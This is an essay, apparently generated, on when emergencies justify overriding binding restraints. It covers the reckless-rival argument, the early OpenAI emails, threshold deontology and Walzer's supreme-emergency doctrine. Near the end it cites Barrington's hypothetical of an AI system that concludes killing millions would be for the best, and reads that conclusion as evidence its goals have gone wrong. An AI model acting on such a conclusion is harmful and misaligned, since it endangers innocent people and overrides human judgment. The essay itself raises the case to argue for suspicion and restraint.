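# Emergency Exceptions to Binding Restraints: Judging the Claim That a More Reckless Actor Will Act First

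## What a binding restraint is, and what it means to override one

A binding restraint is a rule, promise or policy by which a person or institution rules out an act in advance, even if the act later looks useful. Armies promise not to attack civilians, governments renounce whole classes of weapon, and AI companies publish policies on what they must do before they train or release a dangerous model. To override a restraint is to do what it forbids on the grounds that keeping it would be far worse. Moral philosophers and lawyers have long debated whether an emergency can justify this. Those who say yes often rely on the reckless-rival argument, which is that if we do not act, a more reckless actor will, so we should act first.

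On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed the entrepreneur Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and if AI was going to happen anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that might attract many of the fifty or so best researchers. A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, the staff would earn start-up-like pay if the project worked, and the project would support all regulation. Musk replied two hours later that this was probably worth a conversation. By December the two men and their co-founders had announced OpenAI, which now makes ChatGPT. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reprints the exchange from the file of Musk's later lawsuit against Altman.

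The email contains no reason to think Google was reckless. Musk and Altman gave reasons later, in litigation, when each had an interest in how the story was told. Musk's lawyers wrote in the *First Amended Complaint* (2024) that he had tried and failed to stop Google from buying the AI lab DeepMind, and that the purchase put a "rapacious" company at the front of the race. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk, on the witness stand, traced OpenAI's origins to Larry Page, Google's co-founder, calling him a "specieist", someone who unduly favours his own species. According to *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026), Altman instead emphasised in his testimony that the founders did not want any one person in charge of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that matches human ability in every subject.

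Founding the lab did not break a restraint either, since neither man had promised not to build AI. The email shows the argument at an early stage, when the only obstacle was reluctance. The harder cases are those in which an actor has already bound itself.

### Why an actor binds itself

An actor binds itself by limiting what it will later be able to do. It would have little need for such restraints if it could trust its future self to judge each case on its merits. One reason to doubt that judgement is temptation. In September 2017 two of OpenAI's founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Musk and Altman during a negotiation over who would control the company. They admitted that the prospect of financial return in two or three years had driven their decisions, and that they had nearly passed over the question of control as a result. They also told Musk that he might one day keep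 absolute power over AGI "despite current intent to the contrary", so they wanted to avoid any structure in which he could become a dictator if he chose.

Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* observes that people mostly use the reckless-rival argument when they stand to lose something by refraining or gain something by acting. That temptation is a reason to examine this argument especially closely, but it doesn't refute it, since a person with something to gain may still be right about the rival.

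Error is a separate reason to set a rule in advance, and it would remain even if everyone were honest. A decision to override usually rests on a hurried estimate of what a competitor is about to do, and the competitor has good reason to hide it. Even without that hurry, two of OpenAI's founders underrated their own lab. Altman testified that he almost did not start the company because Google seemed so far ahead. Musk wrote in an email that OpenAI was no "serious counterweight" to DeepMind, and he left the board in 2018. A rule set in calmer conditions is less tailored to the situation than a fresh judgement, but it does not change with each new guess about a competitor.

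A binding restraint also gives other people a reason to trust whoever is bound by it. By Altman's account, Musk wanted total control of any for-profit OpenAI at the start and promised to reduce it over time. Altman did not believe him, because in his experience founders rarely give up power over a successful company. A promise that its maker can drop at will gives other people no reason to be less wary. If a rival can see that a restraint is holding, it may hold back too.

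The same evidence does not answer all of these reasons. If a restraint existed only to guard against error, an actor with excellent information could perhaps set it aside. But other people cannot see that information, and they will learn from the override mainly that the restraint gives way under pressure. An actor may therefore be right about the emergency and still do lasting damage to the trust its other promises depend on.

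### Exception, override and revision

On 20 November 2015, Altman sent Musk a plan for the new lab's bylaws in an email that OpenAI has since published. The lab would need the board's consent before releasing any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, and the researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule. Suppose the lab adopted the rule as proposed and now has such a technology, and a careless competitor is about to release something similar.

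If the board meets and consents, the lab has used an *exception* written into the rule. Critics may think the board decided badly, but they cannot accuse the lab of breaking its word. An emergency clause is an exception of this kind that states when an actor may loosen a restraint.

An *override* occurs when the board refuses, or there is no time to ask it, and the chief executive releases the technology anyway because waiting would be far worse. The rule still forbids what the executive did, and anyone who relied on it can demand an explanation, even if the decision was right. Philosophers call this the problem of dirty hands, in which a leader may be right to do something that remains a wrong, and must answer for it.

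If the board instead repeals the bylaw, or narrows it so that it no longer covers the product, that is a *revision*. The lab has not violated the bylaw, but it operates under different rules from then on.

A practical way to tell an exception, an override and a revision apart is to look at the rule afterward. Using an exception leaves the rule in place and unbroken. An override also leaves it in place, but someone has broken it. A revision replaces it with a new rule that governs every later case, including those unrelated to the emergency.

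Actors have reasons to blur these distinctions. Revising a rule in the week it first becomes burdensome has the same effect as overriding it, but the actor doesn't have to defend a breach. An exception as broad as "unless circumstances require otherwise" makes overrides unnecessary because it leaves hardly any restraint to override. If everyone comes to expect an override, the rule has in effect been revised without anyone adopting the revision.

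An exception and an override may permit exactly the same acts, but they differ in when the conditions are set and who can judge whether they hold. A rule that gives way in a catastrophe could be restated as "never do this, except in a catastrophe", and legal theorists dispute whether exceptions are anything more than parts of a longer rule. But whoever drafts an exception sets its conditions before knowing which party will want to use it, can name someone other than the actor to decide whether they are met, and gives everyone else notice. The person who overrides a restraint judges alone, at the moment of greatest pressure, in a case where someone already stands to benefit.

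### Four positions on whether an override can be right

The British philosopher Bernard Williams invented a case structured much like Altman's email, which the University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, "Against Utilitarianism"* abridges. George, a newly qualified chemist in poor health with small children, cannot find work. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. The colleague replies that the research will continue regardless, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a man without scruples who will probably pursue it more zealously. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their total consequences, will say that George should obviously accept. Williams doubted that this was obvious. In his view, the utilitarian overlooks the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what he himself does, rather than for what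 other people do.

*Absolutists* believe that some acts are wrong whatever the consequences. If weapons research of this kind is one of them, George must refuse, and the zealous chemist is responsible for what they then do. Jonathan Glover (2003) criticized this view in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of a paper he first published in English in 1975. He objected that the list of absolute prohibitions would have to be enormous, that nobody has explained how an act gets onto it, and that too many prohibitions leave no permissible way out when things go badly.

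*Threshold deontologists* also hold that some acts are forbidden even when they would do more good than harm, but only until the harm they would prevent passes a high threshold. Slightly slowing a weapons programme would not bring George near that threshold, though saving a city might. It is hard to say where the threshold lies and why it should lie there.

*Supreme emergency* is a narrower doctrine. The political theorist Michael Walzer took the phrase from a 1940 speech by Winston Churchill and used it for an imminent and extraordinary danger that permits a community to break the rule against attacking civilians. Walzer insisted that the rule remains in force and that those who break it bear guilt, so his doctrine describes an override rather than an exception. Because it concerns the survival of communities, George could not appeal to it.

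*Rule consequentialists* count an act as right if it fits the set of rules whose general acceptance would have the best results. They would ask what would happen if chemists generally accepted a rule that let them take such jobs whenever a worse candidate was waiting. Their answer need not be strict, because the best set of rules might well include one for averting disasters. The dispute would then be about how to word that rule and who may invoke it.

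### Three readings of the reckless-rival argument

People who say "if we do not, someone worse will" may mean quite different things by it. On the *prevention* reading, acting first stops the worse outcome or makes it less bad. George's colleague hints at this when he mentions the rival's zeal: with George in the post, the research goes more slowly. The claim compares two futures, and a little arithmetic shows what it requires. Let *H* be the harm that the rival's act would do and *h* the harm that ours would do. Let *p* be the probability that the rival acts if we hold back, and *q* the probability that the rival acts even after we have gone first. Holding back carries an expected harm of *pH*, and acting first carries *h + qH*. Acting first does less harm only if

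(*p* − *q*)*H* > *h*.

If a rival is 90 per cent likely to act when we hold back and still 80 per cent likely to act when we go first, going first reduces the expected harm from the rival by only a tenth of *H*. The harm of our own act counts against that reduction. This calculation leaves out any effect our act might have on how soon or how carefully the rival acts.

Musk now thinks that something of the kind happened with OpenAI. In July 2026 he told The Economist that founding the company as a counterweight to Google, and the later departure of the people who set up the rival lab Anthropic, had unintended "knock-on effects that accelerated AI", according to the transcript in *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). He is not a neutral witness, because he has his own AI company and a jury had found two months earlier that he brought his claims against OpenAI too late, as The News International's *Elon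 Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026) recounts. He and Altman could also both be right, since his remark concerns the pace of development and Altman's email concerned who would get there first.

Musk then drew a different conclusion. He said he could not stop AI even if he wanted to, so he could either be sad about it or "join the club". This is the *no-difference* reading, which holds that the harm will come whatever we do, so our part in it does not matter. Glover discussed this reasoning using the examples of a scientist who takes a job working on chemical weapons and Britain's arms sales to South Africa. He noted that if the excuse works in those cases, it is hard to see what it would not cover, since even a contract killer could say that someone else would take the job.

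Even so, the excuse is hard to answer for anyone who judges acts by their results. A consequentialist compares an act with its alternatives, so Butterflies and Wheels is too quick to dismiss the excuse on the ground that an act with bad consequences is wrong whoever else might have done it. *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan 2011) explains that a consequentialist can condemn an act only if it makes a difference, and so seems unable to condemn acts that are disastrous together but make no difference individually. Glover replied by looking for less obvious effects of refusing. The scientist who refuses can do useful research instead, may influence colleagues, and can campaign against the weapons without looking like a hypocrite. But Glover conceded that these side effects will not always decide the matter. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might have the better case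 for accepting.

Even if the excuse is sometimes good, it shows only that the act adds no harm, which is a much weaker claim than that keeping the restraint would lead to catastrophe. An act that changes nothing averts nothing, so it cannot meet a threshold deontologist's threshold, however low. The no-difference reading even contradicts the prevention reading if a speaker applies both to the same harm. Altman's email avoids this contradiction only because AI was coming "anyway" but its first owner was still undecided. Getting there first might avert a danger that lay in Google's control of AI, but it would not avert one that lay in AI itself.

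On the *fairness* reading, the complaint is that those who keep a restraint are worse off for it. The careful lab loses money, staff and influence to labs that promised nothing. Glover discussed the philosopher David Lyons's comparison with men pushing a car uphill, where the others have to push harder when one of them stops. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on Glover's paper, adds that someone who cares about fairness may object to the shirker even when nobody has to push harder. The complaint can be entirely just, and it supports putting pressure on the shirkers or openly revising the restraint, for example into a conditional commitment, which binds only while others show comparable restraint. It does not show that keeping the restraint for now would be a disaster.

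In one kind of case, the unfair loss to the restrained party is itself the catastrophe. Glover imagined a state that disarms alone under a balance of terror and is annihilated for it. The argument offers a way to avert a catastrophe only when it is read as a claim about prevention, so anyone who argues from such a case is making that claim and needs the same evidence for it.

### The questions a judge of the claim must answer

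An absolutist doesn't ask any of these questions. Everyone else takes them in this order, and a clear "no" to any of the first three defeats a claim of emergency.

1. Is the harm that would follow from keeping the restraint great enough to outweigh a prohibition?
2. Is the danger imminent and extraordinary, or merely grave and possible?
3. Would the more reckless actor really act if we held back, and would our acting first prevent the harm or reduce it?
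4. What would happen if everyone in a similar position could claim the same permission, including those with the worst judgement?
5. How did the claim turn out when governments built weapons for fear of an enemy's weapons?
6. Who may declare the emergency, how long may it last, and who holds the actor to account afterwards?
7. Where a company has written its own emergency clause, what does the clause permit, and did the company change it once the restraint began to cost something?
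8. Could the actor win comparable restraint from its rivals instead of abandoning its own?

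## How much harm must be at stake: threshold deontology

Anyone who wants to override a restraint must at least show that doing so would avert more harm than it causes. Threshold deontologists require it to avert much more, but they have struggled to say how much more, and what follows when the harm is only possible.

### Where the idea comes from

In *War and Massacre*, Nagel (1972) argued against defenders of the Vietnam War who excused attacks on civilians as militarily necessary. He thought that in such cases utilitarian reasons, which concern what will happen, conflict with absolutist reasons, which concern what one is doing to somebody. He held that a person should keep the absolutist restrictions unless the case for breaking them is "overpoweringly weighty and extremely certain". Under this standard, even a very large harm does not justify an exception unless the case is also extremely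 certain.

One of Nagel's examples has the same structure as the reckless-rival argument. A candidate is convinced that the opponent is an unscrupulous demagogue whose election would be a disaster, and that conventional campaigning will fail. The candidate could use blackmail, stuff the ballot boxes or arrange an assassination. Nagel thought there would be something wrong with these methods even if they were legal and did not backfire, because they attack whatever is vulnerable in the opponent rather than what makes the opponent dangerous. He allowed that an extreme case might justify what a milder one would not. He also warned that officials who are allowed to weigh consequences at all will usually find some forecast about freedom or prosperity to ease their consciences.

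Two years later Robert Nozick took a harder line in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He described rights as "side constraints", limits on what anyone may do to a person for any goal, even that of reducing rights violations overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains that nobody may therefore kill one innocent person, even if that is the only way to stop a murderer from killing three others. By the same reasoning, a rival's readiness to do worse does not justify violating someone's rights. But in a footnote Nozick asked whether the constraints hold even against "catastrophic moral horror", and said he hoped largely to avoid the question. Boaheng and Cooper, in *Robert Nozick, Libertarian?*, read the footnote as acknowledging a permission to violate rights in such cases, but Nozick did not commit himself to one.

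The legal philosopher Michael Moore (1989), in *Torture and the Balance of Evils*, asked whether interrogators may torture people for information that could save many lives. He was examining the report of Israel's Landau Commission, which had largely defended the interrogation methods of the country's General Security Service. Alexander (2000), in *Deontology at the Threshold*, summarizes Moore's position: one may not kill or torture an innocent person to save two or three others, but the act becomes permissible, and perhaps obligatory, when enough people are at risk. In a passage quoted by Cook (2017), in *Deontologists Can Be Moderate*, Moore wrote that almost none of an interrogator's real decisions, and perhaps none at all, would reach this threshold. Below it, his ban on torturing the innocent is as firm as an absolutist's. Someone who holds this view should therefore expect most emergency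 claims to fail.

Nagel and Moore disagree about whether an act becomes permissible once the threshold is crossed. Moore holds that it does. Nagel thought that a person may have no choice but to do something terrible, and yet "It does not become all right", because no one could justify it to the victim. A rescuer can tell a passenger left on a sinking ship that the others had to come first, but a torturer can offer a prisoner no comparable justification. Nagel was willing to accept that an innocent person can end up in a moral blind alley, where every course is wrong. On his view, which reflects the idea of dirty hands, the victims still have a complaint when a restraint is overridden out of necessity, and the actor still has something to answer for.

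### Three ways to write the threshold

The earlier inequality for the prevention reading, (*p* − *q*)*H* > *h*, compared the harm that acting first averts with the harm that it does. To keep the next formulas short, let *G* now stand for all the harm averted and *H* for the harm the override does. A consequentialist is satisfied once *G* is larger than *H*. The legal scholars Eyal Zamir and Barak Medina, who wanted to bring moral constraints into cost-benefit analysis, expressed the deontologist's stricter demand as a mathematical function in *Law, Economics, and Morality* (2010). Such a function can take at least these forms:

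- **Fixed:** *G* − *H* ≥ *T*. The surplus of harm averted over harm done must reach a set amount *T*.
- **Ratio:** *G* ≥ *kH*. The harm averted must be at least *k* times the harm done.
- **Combined:** the act must pass both tests.

Suppose only lives are at stake, *T* is 1,000 and *k* is 50. The number of people an act must save then depends on how many it kills.

| People killed | Must save (fixed) | Must save (ratio) | Must save (combined) |
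|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,001 | 50 | 1,001 |
| 10 | 1,010 | 500 | 1,010 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 | 50,000,000 | 50,000,000 |

If the threshold is fixed at a surplus of 1,000 lives, someone who kills ten people must save 101 for each victim, while someone who kills a thousand must save only two for each. At a million deaths, the required surplus is just 0.1 per cent of the number killed. A fixed threshold therefore protects people well against small atrocities, but that protection almost disappears as the number killed grows, which is a serious defect in a test for bombing campaigns or weapons programmes.

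The ratio form requires the same number of lives saved for each person killed. It also becomes an absolute prohibition at the top of the scale, because with about eight billion people alive, no act that kills more than 160 million of them could save fifty times as many. Its weakness is at the bottom, where it permits killing one person to save fifty. The combined form removes both weaknesses. With these numbers, the fixed test sets the requirement for acts that kill up to 20 people, and the ratio test sets it from 21 upwards. A deontologist who instead adds the two demands, so that *G* ≥ *kH* + *T*, would require 1,500 lives saved for ten deaths and 51,000 for a thousand. Both versions require a defense of two numbers instead of one.

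Philosophers who give a figure do not always say whether they mean a ratio of lives saved to lives taken or a fixed surplus. In the later reprint of his essay, which Cook quotes, Nagel gives the example that killing an innocent person might be permissible if it were the only way to prevent fifty innocent deaths. Cook turns this into a ratio of 50 to 1, or 100 to 2, but a fixed surplus of 49 fits the example just as well. If two people had to be killed, the ratio would require saving 100 lives and the fixed surplus only 51.

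The choice also affects how much a claimant can gain by presenting several acts as one. An act that kills ten people to save 500 fails the fixed test by a wide margin, but three such acts, described as a single programme, kill 30 to save 1,500 and pass it. Bundling doesn't change the ratio. The same problem arises with capital punishment. Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule argued that if executions deter enough murders, a state may be morally required to carry them out. *No, Capital Punishment Is Not Morally Required* replies that accepting a threshold does not commit anyone to the death penalty, even if research proves substantial deterrence. No single execution averts a catastrophe. Only the total number of murders deterred over many years could look catastrophic, and a person who argues from that total needs to explain why it is the right unit.

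Most threshold deontologists would also set different thresholds for different restraints, so that a lie takes less to justify than a murder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* calls this a sliding scale and gives the example that stepping on a snail takes less to justify than stepping on a baby. Alexander, the best-known critic of thresholds, wrote the entry with Moore, their best-known defender.

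### Is any threshold arbitrary?

Anthony Ellis in 1992 and Alexander in 2000 asked why the line should be at 1,000 lives and not at 900 or 2,000. Alexander also suspects that deontologists add the threshold only to escape devastating counterexamples, and that nothing else in their theory calls for one.

He illustrated the difficulty with a puzzle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on deontology retells. If the threshold is 1,000 lives and 999 people are in danger, nobody may kill an innocent person to save them. But somebody could put one more person in danger. The killing would then be permissible, and all 1,000 would be saved.

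A deontologist can answer that people may not count dangers they created themselves. That seems right, and the rule is useful against any actor whose own conduct has raised the stakes, such as a government that provoked the enemy it now fears. But the puzzle remains if the thousandth person wanders into danger by accident. That accident makes it permissible to kill someone whom nobody was allowed to kill a minute earlier.

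Perhaps the threshold is merely vague, like the number of grains that make a heap. One grain clearly isn't a heap, and two lives are clearly too few to justify a murder, while ten million may clearly be enough. This helps with the clear cases but doesn't explain why the borderline cases lie around a thousand lives rather than fifty or a million. It also creates a practical problem, because anyone who wants to override the restraint will see every borderline case as above the threshold.

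*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status*, published in November 2025, rejects the appeal to vagueness in a related debate about how much of some capacity a being needs in order to count morally. It proposes that crossing such a threshold changes a being's status moderately, not radically. A threshold deontologist could apply the same idea to killing. If the threshold were 1,000 lives, killing to save 999 people would be wrong but very nearly justified, killing to save 1,000 would be barely justified, and the blame and compensation due would differ only slightly. However, the decision whether to kill would still be all or nothing, as would its effect on the potential victim.

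Another defence is that the wrong of murder and the good of rescue may be incommensurable, meaning that they have no common scale. If so, it is a mistake to ask exactly how much good outweighs a murder. But if neither value outweighs the other across some range, it seems that an actor in that range may choose either way, whereas the deontologist wanted to say that killing is forbidden there. The deontologist also believes that saving a million people outweighs one murder, so the two values must be comparable at that point, and the deontologist still has to say where the range ends.

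Moore compares the constraint to a dam, an image he credits to the philosopher Joseph Raz. Water rises behind the dam for a long time with no visible effect, until it reaches the top and spills over. The image is a good answer to the puzzle about the extra person, since the last drop matters only because of all the water already there. It also shows how a barrier can hold completely up to a point and still be standing after water has passed over it. But it doesn't explain how the height is set. Engineers choose a dam's height by studying the water it must hold back, whereas, as Cook points out, a deontologist has to begin with the constraint and ask how serious it is before looking at any consequences.

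The image also leaves open whether the restraint still applies once the threshold is passed. Suppose an official could kill 10 people to save 1,050, or kill 40 to save 1,100. Both plans pass the fixed test. If ordinary consequentialism takes over past the threshold, the official should choose the second plan, since 30 more deaths save 50 more people. If the restraint still applies, each further killing needs its own justification, and at fifty lives saved per killing, those 30 deaths would have to save another 1,500 people. The second answer is safer for a judge to adopt, because under the first, an actor who has met the threshold once has no further reason to keep the override small.

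Moore returned to Alexander's complaint in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), a chapter in a volume on Alexander's work that Heidi Hurd edited. He argued that the most stringent obligation wins, and that this principle applies both below and above the threshold. Below it, the duty not to kill is more stringent than the duty to avert harm, and above it the order is reversed. If so, the threshold fits within deontology, because a deontologist already has to explain why duties take priority over good consequences in everyday cases. Moore conceded that stringency must be explained in terms that do not assume the answer. Until someone does that, the principle explains why there may be a threshold but does not help anyone find it.

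It also invites the charge that a theory which weighs duties against consequences has become a kind of consequentialism. The ratio form is equivalent to a rule that the actor should minimise total deaths, with each death the actor causes counted as fifty. The total is *G* if the actor holds back and 50*H* if the actor acts, so this rule permits exactly the acts that the ratio permits. Saul Smilansky, whose objection Cook discusses, would call someone who holds such a theory a pluralist who cares about both rules and results, and would reserve the name "deontologist" for absolutists. Cook replies that a view on which fifty lives barely match one murder is hardly an even mix of the two.

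Whose killings carry the extra weight matters more than the label. If every murder weighed as much as fifty deaths, no matter who committed it, one murder would be justified to prevent two, and the reckless-rival argument would succeed whenever the rival was slightly worse than we are. The constraint survives only if the extra weight applies only to the actor's own killings. Each killing a rival might commit then counts as one death, and the rival has to threaten fifty killings before we could be justified in committing one.

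None of these replies produces a number. In his thesis, Cook suggested finding one by democratic appeal to people's moral intuitions. This probably does not answer Alexander, because an average of many people's guesses is not obviously closer to the moral truth than one person's guess. Cook's method may still be good enough for an institution. Legislators who set the voting age at 18 cannot show that 17 would have been wrong, but the rule still works because everyone knew it before the election. A threshold that people agreed on in advance can be arbitrary within a range and still be far better than one an official picks in the week it decides the case.

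### When the harm is only probable

All of these examples assume that the actor knows who will die. A May 2026 blog post, *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases*, presents an objection from Kacper Kowalczyk's paper *People in Suitcases* that drops this assumption. A train is about to kill two people, and pushing a third into its path would stop it. All three are hidden in suitcases, so nobody knows who is where. Each has a one in three chance of surviving if nobody pushes, and a two in three chance if somebody does. Each would apparently want the push, so a constraint against it would protect no one who wants that protection.

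The objection is powerful when everyone has an equal chance of gaining. Overrides in war or an arms race are rarely like that, because people in a city about to be bombed, for example, know that they are the ones who will be harmed.

A deeper difficulty arises when nobody knows whether the catastrophe will happen. The usual way to handle a risk is to multiply the harm by its probability, so a one-in-a-million chance that all eight billion people will die counts as 8,000 deaths. With *T* at 1,000, the fixed test would then permit killing up to 7,000 people to prevent it. The ratio form is stricter but still permits killing 160. For an act that kills ten, a probability of about one in eight million is enough to satisfy the fixed test.

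At that level almost any claim succeeds. An actor who invokes a reckless rival need only say that going first lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million, and nobody can measure a rival's behaviour that precisely. The threshold was supposed to reserve overrides for the rarest cases, but under simple multiplication anyone who can name a large enough disaster meets it. Philosophers call a version of this problem Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger gets your wallet by promising or threatening something so vast that even a minute chance of it seems to outweigh the money.

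Part of the problem comes from counting small chances of catastrophe in *G* but not in *H*. Many overrides carry some chance of causing the very disaster they are meant to avert, and *H* should include that risk. Suppose that going first creates a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. Then *H* is at least 8,000. Under the ratio form, *G* must be at least 400,000, so going first has to remove a risk of at least one in 20,000, fifty times the risk it creates. A claimant who leaves out the risk of going first hasn't done the calculation. Including it doesn't help, however, when an override's harm is certain and limited, as in torturing one prisoner on a remote suspicion.

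A more direct remedy is to set a minimum probability, below which nobody may count a harm towards the threshold. Philosophers have mostly discussed such cut-offs for a different uncertainty, the chance that an act will violate a constraint, as when a mining explosion might throw a bystander into the path of a trolley. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, finds a probability cut-off arbitrary and unmotivated, and the same objections apply here. A deontologist who adopts one therefore has to defend two unexplained numbers, the harm threshold and the probability cut-off.

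Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that the result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Suppose the minimum probability is one in a hundred, and the chance that a rival releases a lethal virus is one in fifty. If that chance is split equally among release by accident, by theft, by order and by mutiny, each has a probability of one in 200 and falls below the minimum. A claimant could also lump unrelated dangers together until their combined probability reaches the minimum. The judge therefore has to fix the description of the danger before anyone estimates its probability.

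A cut-off also takes no account of how large the harm would be. A one-in-200 chance of eight billion deaths amounts to 40 million expected deaths, yet the rule treats it as zero. In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) tried to avoid this by rounding the expected violation instead of the probability. The small risk of killing someone on a drive to the supermarket then rounds down to zero, so one may drive, but an equally small risk of killing a billion people does not. This is a sensible way to judge the harm an act might do, but it does not help with the harm an override is supposed to avert. A one-in-a-million chance of averting eight billion deaths still amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which does not round to zero, so the one-in-a-million claim would count again.

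Barrington noticed another problem with any rule that permits small risks. Someone could divide a forbidden act into many steps, each with a negligible chance of killing anyone, and take them all. He suggested allowing less risk to an actor who has already taken some. The same precaution makes sense for an institution that loosens a restraint gradually.

A standard of proof, unlike a minimum probability, concerns the quality of the evidence rather than the size of the chance. An engineer may know from thousands of trials that a valve fails once in a thousand uses. A minister may guess, without evidence, that a rival is 60 per cent likely to attack. A minimum probability of one in a hundred would admit the minister's guess and exclude the valve failure, while a standard of proof would do the opposite.

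An argument in *Absolutist AI* supports setting the standard high. Barrington considered an AI system that wants to kill millions of innocent people, perhaps because it has concluded that this would be for the best. The system could be right, but it is far more likely that something has gone wrong with its goals. Much the same holds for a cabinet or a company whose analysis recommends an atrocity, which should first suspect the analysis. The false alarms that many such actors would produce between them are a further reason for suspicion.

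How strict a standard of proof is depends on what the actor must prove. If they must prove that the catastrophe will happen, as Nagel's "extremely certain" suggests, then a well-established one-in-three chance of human extinction would not be enough, which few people could accept. If they must prove only that their stated probability is correct, a one-in-three chance would be enough, but so would a well-proven chance of one in a million. This second standard therefore also needs a minimum probability. Even then, it will reject some genuine emergencies, because an unprecedented disaster has no past cases to reason from and a rival will hide the best evidence.

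The most defensible test combines these remedies. The actor should show, with evidence others can check, that the override would reduce the chance of catastrophe by more than a minimum agreed beforehand. *H* includes the actor's own contribution to the danger, and the harm averted must then exceed the harm done by both a large multiple and a fixed amount. Small probabilities still matter. A one-in-a-million risk to everyone alive may well justify spending money, building shelters or opening talks with the rival, because none of these requires breaking a restraint.

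## Whether the emergency is real: Walzer's tests and the bombing of German cities

A danger can be vast and well evidenced and still leave years to deal with it by permitted means. Threshold deontologists ask how much harm an override would avert, but mostly not how soon that harm would occur. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer (1977) made timing a separate condition. He also defined his threshold as a particular kind of disaster rather than a number of lives.

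### What makes an emergency supreme

Walzer wrote that "emergency" and "crisis" are cant words that prepare people for brutality, and that every war is an emergency to those who fight it. He therefore set two tests for a real emergency. The danger must be both imminent and "of an unusual and horrifying kind". Even a danger that passes both tests does not permit attacking innocent people while there are other ways to fight and win, which amounts to a third condition.

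Walzer tests the kind of danger as well as its closeness because people tend to treat closeness as enough. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin predicted that no treaty would stop a country from bombing once its back was to the wall, just as a man about to die will use whatever weapon he has. Walzer answered that we often expect individuals to accept risks, and perhaps death, rather than harm innocent people. A country losing a war may face anything from an indemnity to the murder of millions. Its back is to the wall in each case, but only the gravest of these losses could justify attacking civilians. Walzer took a Nazi victory as his model, and thought that a threat to enslave or exterminate a single nation would also qualify, though he said so "not without hesitation and worry".

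Walzer found it hard to explain why a nation may kill innocent people to save itself when a person may not kill a bystander to save himself. If the reason were only that a nation contains more lives, large nations would have more rights than small ones, which he doubted. His later essay "Emergency Ethics" (1988) gave a fuller answer, which Primoratz (2011) quotes in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*. In Walzer's view, a political community joins the living to the dead and the unborn, so its destruction ends a way of life as well as many lives.

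Walzer contrasted his doctrine of supreme emergency with what he called the sliding scale, on which an army may break more rules the more just its cause is. The sliding scale weakens the rules gradually, and any side that believes in its cause can use it. Under Walzer's doctrine, the rules bind fully until the last moment, and then a leader breaks them outright.

### Churchill and Norway

Winston Churchill, then the minister in charge of the navy as First Lord of the Admiralty, was already using the phrase "supreme emergency" in December 1939, when Britain had been at war for three months and had barely fought. Germany relied on iron ore from northern Sweden. In winter, when the Baltic froze, German ships carried it from the Norwegian port of Narvik down the coast, inside neutral waters that the Royal Navy had no right to enter. Churchill wanted to mine those waters. He told the Cabinet that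 Britain was fighting for the freedom of small countries, and that "Small nations must not tie our hands". He argued that in a supreme emergency, the letter of the law must not obstruct the people whose job is to protect it.

Walzer agreed that Nazism was the kind of danger that could justify an exception, but he thought it was not yet close. No Allied army had fought a battle, the British trusted their navy, and Churchill was hoping for a quick success, not trying to stave off defeat. Churchill wanted to override a restraint "at the first minute rather than the last". The rights at stake also belonged to the Norwegians, who were not the enemy and had threatened nobody. The law of neutrality existed mainly to keep them alive, even if it also protected German ore ships.

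The navy laid the mines on 8 April 1940. Germany, which had been tracking British plans for months, invaded Norway the next day. British troops landed and had to withdraw, and Germany kept its ore for the rest of the war. The British had also greatly overestimated what cutting off the ore would achieve. Hitler made the same mistake, and told one of his generals that without the ore Germany would soon be fighting "with wooden sticks".

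The German chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg had made a similar plea in August 1914, when German troops entered neutral Belgium. He called the invasion a wrong, promised to make amends after the war, and said that necessity knows no law. Walzer thought the speech had exactly the structure of a genuine plea. But the facts did not support it, because Germany was seeking a faster victory and its survival was not at stake. Admitting a wrong is more honest than hiding it, but the admission is not evidence of an emergency.

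### Bombing German cities, 1940 to 1945

After the defeat of France in June 1940, Britain had no army on the Continent and no other great power on its side. Walzer dates the supreme emergency from that summer. The Royal Air Force still had orders to identify its targets and avoid indiscriminate bombing. In November, after a German raid on Coventry, Bomber Command received new orders simply to aim at the centre of a city. Churchill had said in September that the bombers alone provided "the means of victory". Walzer thought nobody had a right to that much certainty, but he agreed that Britain had no other way to take the offensive.

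Walzer gave no weight to reprisal and revenge, the reasons Churchill offered in public. Churchill claimed that Londoners would vote against any agreement to stop the bombing of cities. But a 1941 poll found that demand for reprisal raids was strongest in rural northern counties that German bombers had barely touched. About three-quarters of people there wanted the raids, compared with 45 per cent in central London.

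Walzer defended the decision of 1940 as a wager, since a leader cannot know that bombing will prevent defeat or that nothing else would. The leader accepts a crime that is certain, the killing of civilians, to try to prevent an evil that may not come but would be immeasurably worse. Before doing so, the leader must study the case, take the best advice, look for alternatives, and be neither hysterical nor self-serving. Primoratz thinks this standard is too weak. He argues that because the deaths of innocent people are certain, the leader must hold back unless there are very strong reasons to believe that the attack will work and that nothing else will. Outsiders can also apply his standard more easily, since they can check the reasons for an attack but usually not the leader's state of mind.

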